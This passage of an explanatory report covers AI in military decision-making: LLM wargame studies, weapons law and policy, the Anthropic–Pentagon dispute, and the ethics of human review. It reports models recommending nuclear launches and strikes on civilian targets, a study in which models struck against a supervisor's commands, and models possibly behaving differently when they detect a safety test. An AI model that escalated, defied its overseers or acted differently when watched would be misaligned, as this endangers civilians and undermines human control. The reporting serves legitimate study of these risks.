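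Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested a much simpler decision. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of what the prompt called an academic game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching always won. Each model made the decision 30 times in each situation. The table shows how often five of the models launched when Touchent asked in English.

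| Model | Country is losing | Sides are level | Country is already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched every time in Touchent's game, even when its side was sure to win anyway, but it almost never recommended a nuclear strike in Jensen and colleagues' study. In Payne's games without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost to every other model. With a deadline, it crossed the nuclear threshold in all eight of its games. A purchaser who had seen only one of these tests could have concluded that the model was reckless or too timid, depending on the test.

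### Choosing civilian targets

A model that avoids nuclear war can still recommend bombing a hospital. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) studied this with an adapted version of Rivera and colleagues' simulation. Six invented countries fought an air conflict over 14 turns, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

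| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with at least one strike on a civilian target | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Civilian-target strikes per game | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Dual-use strikes per game | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

These counts cover all six countries in a game. If each country took its full three actions per turn, a game would have 252 actions, and choosing them at random would produce an average of 42 strikes on civilian targets. All three models therefore avoided such targets most of the time, but none did so reliably. Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. The region made little difference to how often the models attacked civilian targets.

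To measure how much civilian harm a model tolerates, Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three real attacks. The number was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Llama's strikes on civilian and dual-use targets averaged 28.4 expected deaths and Gemini's 17.6. Across the models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a shorter test would have made them look more careful.

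The average can also fall while total expected deaths rise. A model that bombs one hospital and nine bridges causes 255 expected deaths, so it scores 25.5 per strike. If it bombs 90 more bridges, its score falls to about 7, although expected deaths rise to 705. Readers therefore need the number of strikes per game as well as the average.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from real wars since 1945, with the names removed. Military law experts wrote checklists, and three AI models used them to mark the answers. In decisions where the law applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent, and three small models 31 to 38.5 percent. The AI markers were also among the models tested, which may have inflated their own scores, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

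The small models matter because they can run on a laptop when jamming cuts the link to a data centre. Compressing them to save memory and time reduced their compliance further, in one case from 31 percent to 7.5 percent.

How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to its legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied with the law less often. Li and colleagues found that when models broke the law, it was mostly because they hadn't noticed that a rule applied. A useful adviser has to notice, for example, that there is a hospital near the target, and a general reluctance to discuss war doesn't help with that.

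### Why models might escalate

Rivera and colleagues suggest that the training text may partly explain why the models escalate, because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than how they calm down. Nobody has tested this directly. Payne adds that Cold War strategists often wrote about tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

Touchent's language experiment gives some indirect support to the idea that associations in text matter. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs in English but only 17 percent in Japanese. Reasoning in Japanese had a large effect even when the prompt was in English, and the Japanese reasoning mentioned moral costs and human lives more often. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of the atomic bombings more strongly. But five of the nine models launched in most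 runs whatever the language, so switching to Japanese is not a general safeguard.

The list of options can also make a model look more aggressive than it is. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their crisis questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the study's topics, models mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy with force held in reserve. Of 40 such alternatives, eight were milder than the model's usual answer and four were more forceful, so the fixed options hid some restraint, but not much.

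Simulated wars also have no real victims. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But people playing a wargame don't face real deaths either, and many would use nuclear weapons to win. Researchers would need to have people play the same games to find out how much of the aggression comes from the models.

Telling a model to avoid escalation doesn't always work. Lamparth and colleagues compared simulations with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the priorities were included, possibly because protecting Americans ranked above avoiding escalation.

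The advice also depends on which country receives it. In Jensen and colleagues' study, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The two countries have different forces and doctrines, so this gap isn't necessarily bias. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the option of a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

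It is less clear whether more reasoning makes models safer. Li and colleagues found that more reasoning helped prevent accidental violations of the law. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic behaviour. When Claude Sonnet's side was already winning in Touchent's game, telling the model to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. Reasoning may help a model identify a legal rule it would otherwise miss, but if its only stated goal is to win, more reasoning may just help it find the winning move.

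### Games and supervised advisers

The main objection to these studies is that having a model play a game with nobody to overrule it doesn't show what would happen if it advised a trained staff. Officers could reject a reckless plan, and the experiments with Israeli personnel described earlier suggest that they are wary of strikes an AI recommends. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and safeguards, which could make it more or less cautious than the public model.

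Jensen and colleagues answer part of this objection. Their models gave advice rather than commanding forces, and military officers judged a sample of the scenarios valid. But the study had no human answers for comparison, and nobody had to act on the advice. The 2025 study of 12 models also reported nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands, which is a serious warning about agents that can act for themselves, but an adviser without access to weapons can't launch a strike.

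A language model could still influence the decision through the options it presents, for example if every plan it drafts begins with an air strike and nobody seriously considers waiting. None of these studies measured this effect.

As with the cybersecurity tests, it is unclear whether the models would act the same way outside a simulation. Touchent presented the decision as a game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so the launch rates may overstate how often those models would recommend a launch in a real crisis. The rates could also be too low if a model acts carefully because it detects signs of a safety test.

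A more convincing experiment would give many experienced staffs the same crisis, have a model advise half of them, and compare the orders they issue. Until someone runs it, the studies are better evidence that a model's restraint can disappear when the situation changes than that AI advice would lead a government into war.

### When two systems react to each other

Speed is a separate danger, because even systems with moderate rules can escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them. Suppose two countries defend a border with automated weapons, each programmed to answer any attack with a slightly stronger one. A stray drone crosses the border and explodes. If each system takes five seconds to respond, they will launch ten strikes in 50 seconds, before an officer who needs a minute to understand the first alarm can intervene. If people on each side took ten minutes over every response, the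 same ten strikes would take 100 minutes, long enough for someone to telephone the other side.

No war is known to have started this way, but financial markets have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive US share prices down sharply within minutes. An automatic five-second halt in a key futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover. No one has the power to impose a similar halt on two hostile armies.

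Payne's games show how an accident can escalate a conflict. When the game randomly replaced a player's move with a more violent one, the opponent saw only the result and couldn't tell that it was unintended. After nuclear threats or strikes, deliberate or not, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The games had no clock, so they don't show how speed affects this risk, but a faster exchange would leave less time to explain a mistake.

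In the best-known case of a person stopping a false alarm, on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system signalled one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, reasoning that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed no missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

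Petrov's few minutes were useful because he could compare the alarm with other evidence and with what he knew about nuclear strategy. A program that passed on every alert above a set level of confidence would have reported an attack. The report might not have led to war, because Petrov had no power to launch missiles and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too.

One case also can't show that people are reliably cautious. Petrov later admitted that he had never been certain, and he believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers trained to follow orders, would have reported an attack. The crew of the Vincennes also had a few minutes to decide, and they shot down an airliner even though their data was correct. Better software could give the next duty officer more time by detecting a launch or a satellite fault sooner, but the officer won't benefit if commanders use the extra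 minutes to prepare a faster counterattack.

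## How much human judgement do law and policy require?

No treaty in force requires a state to have a person approve each attack, or to give an officer like Petrov time to think. International humanitarian law binds everyone who fights in a war, but it sets no minimum level of human control over a weapon. The more specific rules are national policies, which governments can rewrite, and political promises. The table shows the state of law and policy in early December 2026.

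| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires of people |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | Everyone fighting a war | Verify targets, weigh civilian harm and take precautions |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", plus senior approval of some weapons |
| Ukraine's drone rule | Ukrainian forces | A person must choose any human target |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Nothing before 2028 at the earliest, and perhaps nothing binding then |
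| Nuclear pledges | The governments that made them, but only politically | Keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |

### Duties that belong to people

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to people, since software can't have legal duties. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, sets out these duties in the most detail and addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified the protocol, but customary law, which binds all states, includes much the same duties. Officers may use software to help, but they must make the final judgement themselves.

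Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions does not say how much of the work of checking a target a person must do. Its drafters had little reason to specify this in 1977, when people chose nearly every target. The protocol also requires only what is feasible, which depends on the circumstances. A 20-second check might be all that is feasible when rockets are already in the air, but it would be hard to defend for a building that has been on a target list for weeks.

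These duties may still limit autonomy indirectly. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any military truck it finds in a large area over the next two hours. The commander doesn't know where the drone will strike or who will be nearby. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports the Red Cross's warning that difficulty predicting a weapon's effects makes it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians. One reply is that the commander can judge the patrol as a whole. If all civilians have left the area, the expected civilian harm is low whichever truck the drone hits. The disagreement is partly about whether "an attack" means the whole patrol or each strike, which the protocol doesn't settle.

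The protocol also requires its members to check, before they use a new weapon, whether it would be illegal. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon or method of warfare, so a system like Lavender could enter service without this check.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. Its revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity in the original. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a ship's crew facing ten incoming missiles can't deliberate as long as a staff planning a raid. But vagueness also makes it hard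 to show that any weapon violates the standard.

The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and the phrase doesn't appear in its text. It allows the Pentagon to build and use autonomous weapons, provided they pass a review. However, a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop.

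Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or request an operator's input if it can't. They also check that trained operators can readily understand its displays. Clearer displays might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. If a later version has substantially different algorithms, targets or operating environments, it needs both approvals again. The new reviews could catch faults introduced by retraining, but only if officials consider the retraining a substantial change.

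Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, are exempt from the review. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment rather than people. But equipment can have people inside it. A Patriot battery that fires automatically at aircraft approaching a base could qualify, although Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

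Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review.

Maven probably falls outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. Six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 memo apply to such software, but they are looser than the directive. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials on four of the ten said their requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps teach the guidelines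 had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

### Changes under way in Washington

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable but sets no level of human judgement for weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. If it did not, the 2023 text still applies.

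The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, in a document it has not released but Bloomberg has reviewed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine envisions a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor it. It says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement describes current practice, while the passage on autonomous systems comes from a chapter on the future.

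In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review into law and specify what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A drone without a radio link could hardly meet those conditions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

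The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the Senate had not started debating by then. Both chambers have to agree on a final text before any of these provisions can take effect.

### Where other governments stand

The treaty the Red Cross wants would ban weapons like the ten drones that reportedly hunted Russian soldiers near Bakhmut. It could still allow a drone that hunts only radar stations, with limits on where and how long it may search.

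Since 2022 Britain has opposed weapons that work without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one. In June 2026 British defence officials were considering a looser rule. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, there are three different policy wordings among Australia's partners, all based on the same body of law.

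China's public position sounds stricter. Its defence ministry said in March 2026 that weapons using AI must remain under human control, and China supports negotiations at the UN, according to Outlook India. But in a 2018 paper for those talks, China described the weapons it was worried about so narrowly that few would qualify. A weapon had to be lethal, operate without any human involvement, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban based on that definition would not cover a Russian V2U drone that flies without a radio link, because nothing suggests that the drone learns by itself.

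Russia and Israel both oppose a binding treaty, and Russia has long argued that existing law is enough.

Ukraine's ban on drones that choose human targets by themselves is stricter on this point than Directive 3000.09, but Ukraine can change its rule at any time.

### The Geneva talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a text.

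In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and for a possible set of rules, but left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to turn these elements into a binding protocol within a year.

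The members met from 16 to 20 November for a review conference, which is held every five years. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to an Associated Press report cited in NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Nearly 100 states wanted a treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled, and that the final session ran past four in the morning.

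Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as its Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

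The Red Cross regretted the outcome and pointed out that in October 163 states had called for negotiations. They did so in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which has more members than the convention and can pass a resolution over American or Russian objections, but its resolutions aren't binding.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The mine treaty led many armies to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same problem, since the countries most likely to use such weapons have the strongest reasons to stay out.

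Even a strict treaty would not cover most of the software described in earlier sections. The talks concern autonomous weapons and largely exclude decision-support systems. A ban might have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but not Lavender or Maven, because officers approved the strikes in Gaza and Minab. A declaration the United States launched in 2023 covers decision-support software, but it is voluntary.

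### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where neither law nor policy requires a person in the loop, a supplier can try to require one by contract. Anthropic, which supplied Maven's first language models, refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. But in January 2026, the Pentagon decided that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. That includes use in autonomous weapons that pass the review required by Directive 3000.09, since the directive permits them.

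Anthropic rejected the new terms. In February Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes that label as protection against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington.

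Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens privacy. The Pentagon mainly worried that commanders couldn't rely on the software to do a lawful task when they needed it. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

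Each side has a good argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a government that fights badly, but they have no such power over a software company, and a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. However, companies are normally free not to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract without blacklisting the supplier. The government defended the blacklisting by arguing that Claude would otherwise have remained a risk inside other contractors' systems.

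The two courts reached different results under different statutes. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. The statute behind it defines a supply chain risk as an adversary who might sabotage or subvert government systems, and she found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a statute that covers any person who could disrupt or manipulate the technology, whatever their motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might design Claude to refuse national-security work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had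 read the word "manipulate" more broadly than Congress meant.

The September ruling let the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but did not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The cases were about procurement law and free speech, so they did not settle how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

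Other suppliers will find it harder to set such limits. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use.

### Nuclear weapons and the talks in Shenzhen

Governments have made their strongest commitments to human control on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control over decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. These are political promises that no inspector can verify. The Senate committee's draft bill would turn the American promise into law by barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

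The promises cover only the final decision to launch. The draft bill would let the Pentagon use AI to choose nuclear targets. Early-warning software could also influence a launch without breaking any promise. If software had replaced Petrov in 1983 and reported an attack, people would still have decided how to respond.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

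Even a written version of Bessent's sentence might change little, because an officer who draws a box on a map and lets a drone search it is involved in the decision, as is one who approves each strike. The United States took a more practical step after a summit in September, when it announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel might help after an accident like the stray drone in the earlier border example, if officials can reach each other before the automated systems have exchanged several strikes.

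### Who answers when an attack goes wrong

The law holds states and people responsible for an attack, not the software. The official who spoke to NOTUS likewise said that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command. But an AI-assisted attack can involve so many people that it is hard to hold any of them to account. At Minab, those involved included the analysts who left the record uncorrected, the staff who entered it into Maven and the commanders who reportedly set aside the warnings.

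A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever tools they use. If US forces failed to take feasible precautions at Minab, the United States owes reparation even if nobody involved knew that the building was a school. Victims have few ways to enforce this obligation, because international courts can usually hear a case against a state only with its consent.

Prosecuting individuals is harder still, since war crimes generally require intent. An officer who sees a target labelled "naval building" on the screen doesn't intend to kill children. Commanders can also be guilty if they should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing to stop them. But this rule doesn't apply if no person under the commander committed a crime, and software doesn't count as a subordinate. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own decision to rely on the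 system was criminal, and courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough.

Armies can also discipline people for carelessness. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and it punished nobody for the 2021 strike in Kabul. People escaped trial for mistaken strikes well before the Iran war, so AI can't be the main reason they do. But AI could make the problem worse by giving everyone involved a machine to blame. Records of what the software recommended and what each officer saw, like those in the Senate committee's draft, would make that excuse easier to check.

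Suing the manufacturer is unlikely to work in the United States. Relatives of people killed aboard Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal responsibility.

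## Which decisions should stay with people, and what makes their review real?

It would be easier to hold someone responsible for a mistaken attack if a person had made every decision that led to it. But soldiers also kill civilians by mistake. If a machine made fewer such mistakes, more civilians would die if the decision were left to soldiers.

### If the machine made fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks fear is one reason soldiers kill the wrong people. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot first because waiting could get him killed. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin argues that a robot can hold fire when the target is uncertain, even if the enemy then destroys it, because it has no life to lose. Robots also wouldn't take revenge for a dead friend. He writes that if they came to obey the laws of war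 better than soldiers do, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

CNA (2018) describes a case that fits his argument. In May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, Afghanistan, saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. The enemy had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. One person seemed to have a weapon slung over his back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men preparing an attack. They opened fire, killing one girl and wounding four others aged 6 to 17. The girls had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves.

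A robot alone at that post could have waited to see whether anyone fired. But if it had been guarding soldiers there, their commander might have set it to shoot just as early to protect them. Arkin's argument is therefore strongest when robots replace soldiers, but he expects robots to work alongside them.

He is also more cautious than his conclusion suggests. He expects robots to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, and "not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and he thinks a human must always bear responsibility for its use.

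Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, accepted part of Arkin's case in a 2013 report to the United Nations. He agreed that a robot could approach an unidentified person and shoot only if that person fired first. But he asked whether it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical performance could justify doing so.

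### Dignity, mercy and responsibility

Heyns's main objection is that a person should have to make the decision to kill and bear its moral burden. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he said, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. His report also summarises the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that the laws of war implicitly require a human to decide whether to use lethal force. On this view, any death a machine decides on is arbitrary, however accurate the machine is. Human Rights Watch adds that a machine can't understand the value of the life it takes.

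One reply is that a person under artillery fire doesn't get much individual consideration either, since the gunners may see only coordinates. Another is that insisting on a human decision could lead to more deaths. If soldiers clearing a district would kill ten civilians by mistake and machines would kill eight, choosing the soldiers would mean accepting two more deaths to have a human decide. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom CNA cites, see no moral dilemma in using autonomous weapons if the weapons put civilians at less risk than human fighters would. CNA adds that the law might then require armies to use them as a feasible precaution.

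Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that morality limits how we may save lives. Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. But the comparison is weak in the district, because the machine lowers the risk to every civilian there, and most of them would probably choose it if asked. The dignity argument is stronger for enemy soldiers. They gain nothing from a machine that makes fewer mistakes about civilians, and a more accurate machine may kill more of them.

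In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged. He still considers such targeting unethical because he thinks the duty to distinguish between fighters and civilians doesn't rest only on consequences.

Mercy is a separate argument for leaving decisions to people. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, so a machine that followed the law perfectly could have killed him. Heyns worries that if armies hold machines to the minimum standard set for soldiers, they will lose the people who sometimes do better. Soldiers sometimes do much worse, too, and nobody has measured whether mercy in war saves more lives than fear and rage take. Orwell also had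 a chance to feel pity because he could see the man, and an officer who approves a set of coordinates does not have that chance.

Heyns's third concern is responsibility. Programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians may all contribute to a killing without any of them clearly being to blame. He suggests assigning responsibility before armies use an autonomous weapon, and recording and reviewing every lethal attack. These measures could solve much of the problem, but Sparrow points out that many people feel something is wrong with robots killing people even when responsibility is clear.

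Arkin's side has to assume that a machine's low error rate in tests will hold in war, and that armies won't respond by attacking more often. The other side has to assume that people deliberate before they kill, and that a human decision is worth having even when it leads to more deaths. If an officer spends only 20 seconds on a name before approving it, that approval is almost as objectionable under the dignity argument as a robot's decision.

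### What a reviewer needs

Time alone doesn't make a review work. In February 2010, a US drone crew in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours, believing they carried fighters on their way to attack American troops. Analysts watching the video elsewhere told the crew that children were in the vehicles. The analysts had no direct line to the troops, who decided to attack without knowing about the children. By CNA's account, the vehicles were by then about 12 kilometres away. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, and the pilots stopped when they saw people running away in the bright clothes that Afghan women wear. There were 23 civilian casualties.

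People had made every decision, and they had hours to make it. They lacked a piece of information that their own colleagues had.

When software proposes the target, the reviewer also needs information that the software didn't use. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) describes two ways to catch the software's mistakes. In a "human plausibility test", an officer looks at the proposal and some of the data behind it and judges whether the proposal looks right. In the other check, the officer looks at new information. For example, if the software listed a man because of his phone contacts, the officer could find out where he works. This check is more likely to expose an error, because misleading phone data wouldn't affect what the officer learns about the man's job.

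The new information also has to be relevant. Wolf notes that checking whether a person on Lavender's list was male was technically a check of this second kind. Suppose a list of 1,000 names includes 100 civilians, ten of them women. Checking each person's sex removes ten civilians and leaves 90. If evidence about what each person does identifies 80 of the 100 civilians, 20 remain. That check would take longer and remove some real fighters, which Wolf counts as a military disadvantage that an army may weigh against the lives saved.

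A reviewer has to check the location as well as the name, since phone tracking can lead to the wrong man, as it reportedly did in Gaza. Wolf treats the two as separate stages.

Reviewers also need to know where the software tends to fail. If it labels 95 percent of vehicles correctly overall but only 60 percent in snow, the overall figure will mislead an officer reviewing targets in snow. Wolf thinks armies should begin by measuring how often a system wrongly flags civilians, because that shows how much an extra check would help. A check that halves the errors prevents 100 mistakes per 1,000 targets if 20 percent are wrong, but only five if 1 percent are. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), written for the US Army War College, proposes courses and simulated missions to certify people who use autonomous weapons. Similar certification would make sense for people who review target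 lists. The cadets and soldiers in the experiments described earlier did not defer much to the machine, but some of them could see the target for themselves.

An officer who spots a mistake must also be free to act on it. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that reviewers need authority and institutional support as well as training and time. Penalties for refusing can be subtle. If an officer has to explain every refusal to a superior but not approvals, approving is the easy choice at the end of a long shift. Requiring a short written reason for both would remove that difference.

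Counting refusals is a poor test of whether reviewers feel free to refuse, because a low number could also mean that the list is good. Armies could instead borrow a method from airport security, where software adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. They could add targets they know are wrong to the list, and have the system withdraw them before anyone can attack. If reviewers approve most of the planted targets, their review is a formality regardless of the rules.

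Finally, someone who learns something new has to be able to stop the attack. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan could stop, but they noticed the women only after firing. The analysts knew about the children earlier but had no way to call off the attack. Heyns warns that a supervisor may be unable to use the power to override an autonomous weapon in time, because the machine acts faster than a person can follow. When there is time for a person to answer, a safer design cancels the attack if nobody confirms it, although it would miss some real targets when the radio link fails.

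### Why proportionality resists calculation

A reviewer can find out whether a building is a school, but will find it much harder to check whether the expected civilian deaths are "excessive", because there is no correct answer to compare the decision with. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage can change from one day to the next. Destroying a bridge is worth far more the day before an enemy column crosses it than the day after. The law leaves this judgement to a reasonable commander acting in good faith.

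In 2011 the United States introduced "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set how many expected civilian deaths a commander could accept without asking a superior. The values determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. But commanders can easily come to treat such a limit as the standard for an acceptable strike. If the limit is ten and the forecast is nine, a strike may seem acceptable even when the target is a single lookout. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

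Forecasts also tend to miss harm beyond the blast. CNA describes an air strike by the US-led coalition on a bridge in Raqqa, Syria. Nobody reported any civilian deaths, but the bridge carried the city's main water pipe, and its destruction left an estimated 200,000 people without safe water.

Better software might predict that bombing a bridge will cut off the water supply, but it can't determine whether destroying the bridge is worth that harm. An army could program a rule, such as accepting up to two civilian deaths for each enemy vehicle. But the person who chose that number would have made the decision months earlier, without knowing what the vehicle was doing or who was standing beside it.

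### How many reviewers an army would need

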